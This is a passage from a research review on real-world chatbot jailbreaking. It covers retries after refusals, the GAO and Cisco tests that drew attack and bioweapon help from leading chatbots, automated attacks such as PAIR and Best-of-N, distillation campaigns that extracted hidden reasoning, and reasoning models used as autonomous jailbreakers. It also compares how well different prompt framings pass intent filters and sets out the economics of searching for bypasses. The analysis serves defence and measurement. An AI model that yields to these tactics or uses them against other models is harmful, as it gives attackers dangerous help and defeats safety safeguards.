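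The same method found fewer than five tactics per prompt in attacks by PAIR and TAP, two automated systems that search for jailbreaks. People typing by hand used more tactics per prompt, so counting tactics evidently doesn't separate simple bypasses from sophisticated attacks.

The catalogue can't show how common jailbreaks are because of how the team chose the prompts. They started with single-exchange conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, which left out anyone who met a refusal and tried again in the same chat. They then removed prompts that a lightly trained safety model could handle, to exclude plain harmful requests.

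### What users did after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closest to counting how often people resubmit or rephrase requests in real logs. The study covers 15 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a larger version of WildChat, with conversations from 2023 to 2025. It focuses on English-language conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool found at least a slight sign of risk in the opening message. In the groups with enough data for a precise estimate, the models refused 22,242 of these opening messages.

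Users sent another message in the same chat after 3,046 of the refusals. Kireyev used a language model to classify those messages. The table combines the results with the number of refusals, so the smaller figures are approximate.

| What the user did next in the same chat | Number | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 19,196 | 86.3% |
| Repeated or reworded the request | 1,546 | 7.0% |
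| Used role play, a public jailbreak prompt, manipulation or threats | 517 | 2.3% |
| Sent an empty message | 395 | 1.8% |
| Complained, changed the subject or did something else | 588 | 2.6% |

An empty message gives the model another chance to answer, so it works much like resubmission. Nearly all of the heavy use of empty messages came from one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of whose follow-ups were empty. Kireyev checked some of those conversations and found that the model had often gone on to produce what it had just refused.

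If empty messages are included, users repeated or reworded a request almost four times as often as they used a recognisable jailbreak tactic. Most of those tactics are also simple. The study had no category for automated search, so it can't show how often people used it.

Some of the repeated requests were probably innocent. The study also counts statements that the model was unable to do something as refusals, and a user might reasonably explain a harmless request again. Even after the model had answered, 83% of follow-ups repeated or refined the original request. Jailbreak tactics are more closely tied to refusals, making up 19.5% of non-empty follow-ups after a refusal and 6.5% after an answer.

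The 86% who sent nothing more could have tried again in a new chat, and the logs contain many signs of this. Kireyev paired refused prompts with very similar prompts that the same model had answered. In the three largest WildChat groups, both prompts came from the same internet address in around four in five pairs. One request, for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin, appeared word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. Because Kireyev looked for similar prompts, the pairs don't show what share of refused users tried again.

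The pairs were part of a test of whether refusals make people leave. Since refusals are partly random, comparing such cases helps separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request. In seven of the 13 groups, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the chat. Kireyev found no clear effect in the other six. Refusals seem to discourage some people, though some who left may have tried again elsewhere.

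### How many people say they have tried

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly in the summer of 2024, so the results count people rather than conversations. Just over a quarter said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, and about half of those had done so several times. Of those who remembered a refusal, about two-thirds had tried to get past one.

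Their reasons were mostly unthreatening. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and looking for specific information were about equally common, and many people gave more than one. One participant was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. Grosse and Ebert didn't ask what methods people had used, so the survey can't show how many repeated the request and how many tried something more elaborate.

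Two-thirds of refused people in the survey said they had pushed back, whereas only one in seven refusals in Kireyev's logs led to another message. The figures are compatible because one person can meet many refusals. Someone who pushed back against one of 20 refusals would answer yes to the survey but add 19 abandoned chats and one retry to the logs.

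## Tests of how far repeating and rewording requests can get

Most refusals in the chat logs ended the conversation, but controlled tests can show what happens when someone keeps trying. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning terrorist attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, the investigators triggered each chatbot's safeguards and got past them every time.

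Persistent users can succeed by repeating a request or by changing it after seeing why it failed. Researchers have measured how well each approach works, but their results depend heavily on how many tries they allow and how they judge the answers.

### GAO's covert test

GAO tested each chatbot once. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and the other two to one about attacking the electrical grid. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, an article about the test, the consultant Brinsa (2026) says the investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI.

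The investigators began with prewritten prompts from academic studies, the US standards agency NIST and the research organisation MITRE. These prompts failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the chatbot's previous answers, and this worked on all four.

The test is one of the few that compare published prompts with ordinary back-and-forth conversation. The published prompts did worse, which fits the low success rates that *PrompTrend* reported for jailbreaks from online communities. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the investigators had already seen how each chatbot refused before they started improvising.

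GAO withheld its prompts and describes the methods that worked only as common ways to bypass safeguards. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its reply, didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The investigators therefore probably used a pretext, at least with Claude. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the investigators used automated search, so the bypasses were probably simple.

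The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) tests took a lot of work. Investigators sent one company's chatbot more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). They started with free accounts, then paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok subscriptions to get higher usage limits. GAO allowed up to 24 working hours per chatbot, and each test took less than 12 hours. If those were also working hours, some tests may have run into a second day.

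Three companies took some action against the investigators' accounts, but only after the investigators had the information they wanted. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the account after testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

The safeguards look much better in the companies' own figures. One company told GAO that about a third of its chatbot's answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful, which leaves almost no room for harmful answers. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO counted whole tests rather than single responses, so its failure rate was 100%. Both figures could be correct, since one bad answer among hundreds may be all an attacker needs.

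### How useful were the plans?

GAO asked experts, including the commander of a bomb squad in a major metropolitan area, to review the information. According to FedScoop, the experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and the grid attacks would have an effect. Investigators also visited the suggested locations and checked whether buying the materials would trigger reporting rules. They didn't build anything, and GAO says it couldn't verify every step.

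The site visits showed that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. GAO still called the information viable, meaning that a person could probably carry out a plan based on it. This is a lower standard than being likely to succeed, which would also depend on the police, the weather and other factors.

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new but argues that the chatbots combined it into a plan within hours rather than weeks or months. Saving that much time would be substantial uplift, but GAO had no comparison group working with a search engine, so it didn't measure how much time the chatbots saved.

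All four tests succeeded, but with so few tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about half to 100% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a success rate of about half would be a poor result for safeguards against mass-casualty attacks.

We can't use the test to compare the companies. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that GAO ran each test once and didn't disclose which chatbot produced which plan. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models and said it couldn't verify the findings.

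All four companies say they have improved their products since the spring. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models, and the tests also came before Fable 5. Checking whether the improvements work would require repeating the test with improvised follow-ups, because the older models had already refused the published prompts.

### Tests with more chatbots

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes Cisco's 2026 tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The researchers gradually steered conversations around the models' restrictions and got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The success rate ranged from 8% to 88% across the 15 models.

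The Next Web's conclusion that five turns are enough to get past the safeguards is true of only some conversations, since the most resistant model withstood 92% of the attacks. The article doesn't name that model or explain how Cisco decided that an answer was harmful. It also doesn't report how many conversations Cisco held with each model, so we can't tell how precise the rates are.

Gradual steering needs no special software. Amy Chang, who leads the research team, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. According to the article, OpenAI's internal tests had already shown by 2024 that extended questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT.

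Hundreds of real users also began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in summer 2025. Experts who examined some of the conversations found ChatGPT's information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. The article doesn't say whether ChatGPT had refused these users first, so they may not have needed to bypass its safeguards.

A test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, suggests that many users wouldn't need a jailbreak. In November and December 2025, testers posing as teenagers asked ten chatbots for help planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%.

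The chatbots differed widely. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Claude and Snapchat's My AI were the only two that refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

The two tests counted different things, so those results don't necessarily conflict with GAO's, in which all four chatbots refused at first but eventually gave in. The campaign group's examples of assistance include maps of a high school campus, which a search engine could also provide, whereas GAO was trying to get a whole plan. Claude's strong result also measures how it answered individual messages, while GAO's investigators had hours to keep trying to get a chatbot to comply.

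### What another try is worth

The simplest form of persistence is resubmission. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time it receives a request, and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

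The table shows how quickly small chances add up.

| Chance per try | After 5 tries | After 20 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 12% | 47% | 92% | over 99.9% |

OpenAI's figures from the GAO test illustrate how a low failure rate can add up over many responses. If each response had an independent 0.9% chance of breaking the company's policy, the chance of at least one failure in 325 responses would be 95%. This is only a rough guide, because many of the prompts weren't direct requests for forbidden information, and improvised follow-ups aren't independent.

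By the same calculation, repeated attempts narrow the gap between Cisco's best and worst models. Against a model with an 8% success rate, an attacker would need nine independent conversations for a better-than-even chance of success. After 25 conversations, the chance would be about 88%, the same as for a single conversation with the weakest model. The attacker still has to make more attempts against a safer model, which gives the company more chances to notice.

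Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, repeating each one unchanged 100 times. They counted a request as successful if at least one answer was harmful. According to an AI judge that looked for specific, convincing answers, half of the requests succeeded. In the team's main experiment, which used the same requests without a jailbreak, the same judge had found no successes.

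If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would mean a chance of about 0.7% per try. A test that sent each of the 50 requests once would then find no harmful answers 71% of the time, so a perfect score on such a test is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

The experiment may still overstate the danger. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Judges also make mistakes, and are more likely to make at least one when they read more answers to a request. If a judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 100 as harmful and read 100 answers to each request, it would report a success for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

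The formula can also overstate how much repeating requests helps, because some requests are much harder than others and more tries achieve very little once the easier ones have succeeded. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per try of answering each request in one half of a test and never answers those in the other half. The average chance per try is 10%, so the formula predicts success on 65% of requests after ten tries and nearly all of them after 100. The true figures would be 45% and 50%.

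Kireyev's logs showed that real users benefit from this randomness. But few people would send the same request 100 times by hand, and a company that reviewed the whole account would find 99 refusals more suspicious than one.

### Learning from refusals

Users can also learn from refusals, as the election manipulation company did when it learned to tone down its requests to Claude. If people can learn this way, their odds of success should improve with each try, and the formula for independent tries will underestimate those odds.

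Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind WildChat, tracked this process in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* using PAIR, an automated attacker that revises each prompt based on the reply. PAIR had to get past a filter that blocked requests it classified as malicious. The table compares the results with two calculations that assume the attacker learns nothing.

| Step | Attacks that had succeeded | Independent tries at 12% each | Constant odds, counting only attacks that succeed by step five |
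|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | At least 20% |
| 2 | 26% | 23% | At least 40% |
| 3 | 36% | 32% | At least 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% | At least 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 47% | 100% |

By step four, the attacker had succeeded twice as often as expected if each try were independent. Feedback from refusals may not explain the whole difference, because the sample seems to include only attacks that eventually worked. The study labels them successful attacks, and every one had succeeded by step five.

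The same kind of attack succeeded far less often across a full set of requests. It worked on 2.2% of 3,817 harmful requests against an open-weight OpenAI model, and on 0.9% when the model was protected by a filter that judged users' intent.

Leaving out failed attacks makes any attacker's success rate look high by the later steps. If every step had the same chance of success, at least 80% of the attacks that succeed within five steps would do so in the first four. An attacker that learned nothing could therefore match the 80%, so the comparison with 40% isn't evidence of learning.

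The timing of the successes is better evidence. If the odds of success stayed constant, each step should bring no more new successes than the one before, because fewer attacks remain. The first three steps brought 12, 14 and 10 new successes out of 100 attacks, but the fourth brought 44, which is too large a jump to be plausible as luck. The attacker's prompts probably improved, although we can't use a sample without failures to measure how much this raised the overall success rate.

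It is also unclear how much seeing the refusals helped the attacker. The team used settings meant to make a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so resubmitting a prompt unchanged should have achieved little or nothing. But an attacker might have done well by rewording its prompts without seeing the replies. To separate the effect of rewording from the effect of seeing the refusals, the researchers would need a second attacker that reworded its prompts just as often but saw no replies.

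If attackers, whether people or software, benefit mainly from the content of refusals, a detailed explanation of why a request broke the rules could help them fix the request. But a company gains little by making its refusals less informative if most of the benefit comes from trying different wordings.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

In the 2024 paper *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded harmful requests as questions about the past. Direct requests to GPT-4o succeeded 1% of the time. With up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each request, the success rate rose to 88%, as judged by GPT-4.

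Twenty independent tries with a 1% success rate each would have reached only 18%, so most of the increase came from the change of wording. The model's refusal training evidently hadn't carried over to a trivial change of grammar. But when the researchers added past-tense examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training, it learned to refuse past-tense requests.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues used software to make random changes to a request, such as shuffling letters or changing capitals, until one version worked. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

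The success rate climbed gradually as the number of tries grew from a few to thousands, as we would expect if some requests were much easier than others. If all the requests had been equally difficult, a chance of about one in 4,500 per try would have been enough to reach 89%, but success would have been very rare in the first 100 tries.

Best-of-N is difficult to classify. Each try is a crude rewording that anyone could type, but nobody would type 10,000 of them by hand, so in practice the attack requires a program. It counts as sophisticated because it uses systematic search, even though writing the program requires no understanding of how the model works.

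In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues argued that attacks spread over several messages often beat single prompts by a wide margin mostly because they give the attacker extra tries, not because gradual persuasion is especially powerful. Once they allowed for the attacker's ability to learn from refusals, a long conversation was roughly as effective as repeating single-message attacks several times.

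A five-turn conversation like those in Cisco's test gives the user up to five chances to get a harmful answer, so it should succeed more often than a single prompt even if the gradual steering achieves nothing. To show that the steering helps, the researchers would have to compare it with five separate prompts. The published account doesn't mention such a comparison.

More recent models resist some of these methods much better. Zhao and colleagues found that, depending on the test set, PAIR succeeded on 4% to 75% of requests against the older GPT-4.1-mini and 0% to 2% against GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025.

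GPT-5-mini did much worse against X-Teaming, an automated attack that holds whole conversations, which succeeded on 37% to 54% of requests. X-Teaming may have succeeded more often partly because it made more attempts, since the team kept each attack's original settings and didn't give them equal numbers of tries. That makes the result less clear evidence against Yang and colleagues' argument.

None of these figures describes the leading models of late 2026. The GAO and Cisco tests are closer, and they suggest that long, improvised conversations could still get past leading models earlier that year. The published prompts that GAO's investigators tried first all failed, so improvement against known attacks may be weak evidence of how a model handles a persistent person.

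### Why success rates differ between papers

Two papers can test the same attack on the same model and report very different success rates. To show how this happens, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and scored the answers in three ways.

Keyword matching, the crudest method, counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second method uses a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third uses the AI judge from the resubmission experiment to check whether an answer is specific and convincing. The table gives averages across the three models for five of the attacks and for plain requests.

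| Method | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Optimised string of characters | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the worst according to the AI judge. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching had counted these as jailbreaks because they contained no refusal.

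For the other attacks, it's harder to tell which score is right. The classifier found no successes for fictional scenarios, while the AI judge found them in more than a third of cases. The classifier may have missed harmful information inside a story, or the judge may have scored vivid stories too highly. The team had no independent human labels to check the scores against.

The number of tries can also change which attack ranks higher. In the main experiment, the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 answers for each request, while the fictional scenario got one. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points on Vicuna. When the researchers then allowed each method up to five answers, the fictional scenario led by 50 points. They also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

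A paper using the first setup could recommend that companies focus on users who keep rewording their requests, while a paper using the second could recommend focusing on requests framed as fiction. Either recommendation would depend on how many attempts the researchers allowed each method, not on how many attempts real users make.

The results also don't show clearly whether sophisticated attacks work better than simple ones. Persuasion succeeded about twice as often as optimised strings, which software refines over 250 rounds, when the AI judge scored the answers, but only about a third as often when the classifier did. Persuasion also got more tries, since the researchers used five techniques for each request but generated only one final answer for each optimised string. An AI model wrote the persuasive versions, so a person typing their own might do better or worse.

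## Known sophisticated attacks, and why reports may miss others

In the clearest confirmed cases of systematic jailbreaking, AI companies copied a rival's model and a network sold illicit access to an image generator. Both needed a method that kept working across a huge number of requests. Most malicious users want much less, so a simple trick is enough.

Published cases include only the attackers somebody caught, and skilled attackers may be harder to catch. If 95% of detected cases are simple, the true share of simple cases could plausibly be as low as 66% or as high as 99%, depending on how well companies detect simple and sophisticated attacks.

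### Twelve thousand ways to ask for Claude's reasoning

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

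These companies especially want the reasoning Claude works through before it answers. Anthropic withholds the full text of this reasoning to make copying harder, so a prompt that gets Claude to reveal it is a jailbreak, even if the text is harmless.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. The vast majority failed. The company then ran a much larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. Anthropic doesn't name the company or say how many requests succeeded.

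The search was systematic, but the techniques it found may have been simple. Other companies succeeded with plain instructions or by asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited the way Anthropic's systems keep track of hidden reasoning between requests, which required more technical knowledge.

The table gives Anthropic's figures for five campaigns, with approximate daily averages.

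| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, 12,000 test requests would take about six minutes. Alibaba's software also added the same instruction to each request for reasoning, so counting messages would greatly overstate the number of jailbreaks people wrote, as it would with EvilTokens.

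Anthropic seems to have had trouble measuring the distillation campaign it says Alibaba ran against Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that the company told US senators in June that the campaign had involved nearly 29 million exchanges since April. Anthropic's later count for May to July was about five times as high. Either the campaign grew very quickly or the first count missed much of it.

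Anthropic is the source for all these figures and the claim about who was responsible. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and pointed out that distillation is a common technique. Anthropic agrees that it is common but objects to the fake accounts and the concealment. Alibaba hadn't responded when the article came out.

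Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking abilities and turned to models with weaker safeguards, so even an attacker with plenty of resources may prefer an easier target. It had written practice problems from public lists of software flaws. After the switch, it collected answers from another American company's leading model and mostly used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade them.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group it calls Storm-2139 ran a criminal business built around getting past safeguards. It says the group used stolen API keys and its own software to make thousands of harmful images with OpenAI's DALL-E, which Microsoft offers to business customers. Many of the images showed celebrities in sexual situations without their consent. These are allegations in a civil case, not findings by a court.

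To help users get past the filters, the software tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting their prompts into safer ones, and it recorded when the system rejected a prompt. Microsoft says this let the group work out how to avoid the filters. The software also gave less skilled customers a simple form to fill in, so they didn't have to write code.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network's members into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices, and they gave customers detailed instructions for making forbidden images. According to a tip sent to Microsoft's lawyers, one service had more than 3,500 users. The lawyers received several emails from suspected members trying to blame each other, so this number may be unreliable.

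Building the service took skill, but the prompts may have been ordinary. Microsoft left them out of its court filings to avoid spreading them, so outsiders can't tell whether the group found an obscure technique or just learned which words to avoid. Some users also weren't trying to get past the filters. Of the seven unnamed users in the complaint, three had apparently used the stolen access without making anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

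Microsoft discovered the activity in late July 2024, sued in December and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says this cut off the group's revenue. The complaint doesn't say how long the group had been operating before Microsoft noticed.

### Why most attackers stop at something cheap

The distillers and Storm-2139 had money at stake, could use a successful method many times, and wanted things that a plain request usually wouldn't get. A rough calculation shows why these conditions make a systematic search for such a method worthwhile.

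Suppose that each try costs ten cents and a false job title works one time in 20, so a useful answer costs $2 on average. An attacker could instead spend $1,000 searching for a better prompt that works half the time, which would cut the cost of each answer to 20 cents. The search pays for itself after

$$n^* = \frac{F}{c/p_{\text{simple}} - c/p_{\text{search}}} = \frac{1000}{2 - 0.20} \approx 556$$

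answers, where *F* is the cost of the search, *c* is the cost of a try, and each *p* is a chance of success. Someone who wants one answer should lie about their job. Someone who wants a million answers would save about $1.8 million by searching first. If the simple method never works, searching can be worthwhile even for a single answer, provided that the answer is valuable enough and no other model will give it.

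*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) made a similar argument about attacks on machine learning in general. Computing gradients means using a model's internal workings to calculate which small changes to an input would fool it. Researchers had published many such attacks, but the paper argued that real attackers used simple tactics. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they said this was because attackers choose the cheapest strategy that achieves their goal.

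Their main evidence came from a security company's detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, so experts had to check them. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team examined 100 of the others and found tricks such as cropping, hiding or stretching a company's logo, some of them decades old. They also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients.

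However, the sample contained only pages for which the detector's result was uncertain. The experts would never have seen a page optimised so well that the detector rated it safe with high confidence. In its slides, the team asks whether real attackers compute gradients and answers, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Later papers can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, but it cites Apruzzese and adds no new cases. It also notes that outsiders normally can't send test inputs to an intrusion detector and see the results. Anyone can do this with a chatbot, so the argument that sophisticated attacks take too much effort is weaker there.

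Microsoft's testers similarly report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. In one test, a model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when the same instructions appeared on top of an image. Gradient methods also take a lot of computing power and usually need access to the model's internal workings.

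Bullwinkel and colleagues add that handmade jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than machine-optimised strings of characters. But they give no numbers for this or for their success rates. Their experience is mainly evidence about what works for professional testers.

An attacker can also be sophisticated without computing gradients. In another of Microsoft's tests, the team used prompts in a less common language to learn about a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the product write a program to run those functions, and used the program to extract private data. They wrote all the prompts by hand, but few people could have planned the attack. So even if criminals don't use gradients, that doesn't mean they use only simple methods.

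### Correcting for attackers nobody caught

Suppose a company's investigators find 100 jailbreak users, of whom 95 used simple methods and five used sophisticated ones. If the company catches half of the people who use simple methods, there were 190 of them in total. If it catches only 5% of the people who use sophisticated methods, there were 100 of them. The true share using simple methods is then 190 out of 290, or about 66%, rather than the 95% the investigators saw.

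Reports may also understate the share of misuse that relies on simple jailbreaks. For example, a company might catch 95 people using simple jailbreaks and five using sophisticated attacks. If it caught only 10% of the simple group, because they all gave plausible pretexts, and half of the sophisticated group, because their attacks all looked odd, the actual totals would be 950 and ten. The true simple share would then be about 99%, rather than the reported 95%.

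In general, if *d* is the simple share of detected cases, and *a* and *b* are the chances of catching a simple and a sophisticated user, the true simple share is

$$s = \frac{d/a}{d/a + (1-d)/b}.$$

| Simple users caught | Sophisticated users caught | True simple share if 95% of detected cases are simple |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% |

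Only the ratio of the two detection rates matters. For users of sophisticated jailbreaks to be the majority, the company would have to be more than 19 times as likely to catch someone using a simple jailbreak as someone using a sophisticated one. That is a large gap, but isn't impossible if the best attackers leave almost no trace.

Companies such as Anthropic publish only selected cases, so *a* and *b* should be the chances that a user is both caught and written about. If a company is ten times as likely to catch a simple user as a sophisticated one, but ten times as likely to write about a sophisticated user it has caught, the two groups will appear in its reports in their true proportions.

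The correction also can't account for a group that is missing from the reports, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. If 20 sophisticated operations were active and each had an independent 5% chance of detection, there would be a 36% chance that the company caught none of them.

The features that the distillers and Storm-2139 share may partly reflect this bias. Millions of requests from thousands of fake accounts are hard to hide. Someone who developed an elaborate jailbreak on a private copy of an open-weight model, then used it twice on a commercial one, would be much harder to find. We therefore can't conclude that sophisticated attackers always work on a large scale.

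### What is known about detection rates

Threat reports don't give the share of malicious users a company catches, and companies couldn't easily calculate it because they have no list of the users they missed. An outsider can avoid this problem by posing as a malicious user. In GAO's covert test, the companies detected between one and three of the four users, depending on whether deleting parts of the chat history counts as detection, and none in time. Four tests are far too few for a reliable rate, and GAO didn't try a sophisticated attack for comparison.

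Investigators could also check how many of the attackers they found through exposed logs the AI company had already banned. If it had banned eight out of 20, that would suggest a detection rate of about 40%, though the result would apply mainly to attackers careless enough to leave their logs exposed.

Laboratory tests give a better idea of which prompts stand out. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on 11 models, using 100 harmful requests. A second copy of each model acted as a filter and rated how likely each request was to be seeking harmful output.

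| Type of prompt | Average share that passed the filter |
|---|---|
| Public-style prompt telling the model to ignore its rules | 0.2% |
| Four methods that disguise the request with code, ciphers, reversed text or nested stories | 2% to 16% |
| Request framed as part of a novel | 50% |
| Request framed as material for safety training | 53% |
| Request reworded as a question about the past | 75% |

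The filter caught the odd-looking prompts far more often than the ordinary-looking ones. This makes the 99% scenario more plausible than the 66% one for companies that rely on the wording of single prompts. But odd-looking prompts aren't always sophisticated. The filter caught nearly all the prompts copied from public sources, which take no skill to use. If a company using this filter found equal numbers of people who pasted such prompts and people who asked about the past, the second group would actually be about four times as large as the first. Reports may therefore overstate how common copied prompts are compared with pretexts, even if their total for simple methods is roughly right.

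The rates also depend heavily on the model that does the filtering. GPT-5 let through 1% of the requests framed as fiction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash let through all of them. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how many innocent requests the filters would block, and a company with real customers might have to use a more lenient setting. Companies also look for stolen keys, linked accounts and long runs of refusals, which the experiment didn't cover. An automated search that produces thousands of refusals might be easy to spot this way, even if every prompt looks ordinary.

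### AI models as automated attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested whether a reasoning model, which plans its answer before giving it, could jailbreak other models without human help. They gave four reasoning models one set of written instructions and a harmful goal. Each attacker had ten turns of conversation with each of nine target models. The test covered 70 harmful requests, and AI judges scored the answers.

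For 68 of the 70 requests (97%), at least one conversation got an answer with the highest possible harm score. But each request had 36 combinations of attacker and target, so if the conversations were independent, a success rate of only about 9% in each would be enough to reach 97%.

Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 drew a response with the highest score from at least one target on 90% of requests. Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%, largely because it kept revealing its strategy to the target. At least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests and against Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave a response with the highest score on more than about 4% of them, though a direct request had only one chance to work.

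The attacking models mostly used methods that a person might try. They used flattery or friendly conversation in about 85% of their messages, gave an educational or research purpose in 69%, and posed a hypothetical situation in 66%. Their instructions suggested all three methods, and Hagendorff and colleagues found little creativity beyond them. The percentages show that models can carry out simple persuasion when told to, but not that they would do so without those suggestions or that flattery works best.

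This makes it harder to sort jailbreaks into simple and sophisticated. The 36 conversations together show a systematic search, but an investigator who saw only one would probably record a polite user with a false educational purpose. Automation can also make prompts look less odd. Xu and colleagues used a model to surround harmful requests with realistic detail, and reported success rates above 95% in several tests, although their judge counted a response as a success if it contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse.

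Cheap automation also weakens the economic reason for sticking to simple methods. If a reasoning model cut the cost of the search in the earlier example from $1,000 to $10, the search would pay for itself after six answers instead of 556. However, some of the attacking models in the study didn't always continue as a human criminal would. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sometimes stopped after a successful jailbreak, citing ethical concerns. The study's models are also well behind those of late 2026, which are probably better at attacking but may also be harder to jailbreak.

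## Which jailbreaks to fix first

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models because of a bypass that mostly consisted of rewording a refused request. Anthropic tested the bypass and found that attackers could get the same help from weaker models. The company blocked it anyway, which seems to have made Fable 5 worse at ordinary programming.

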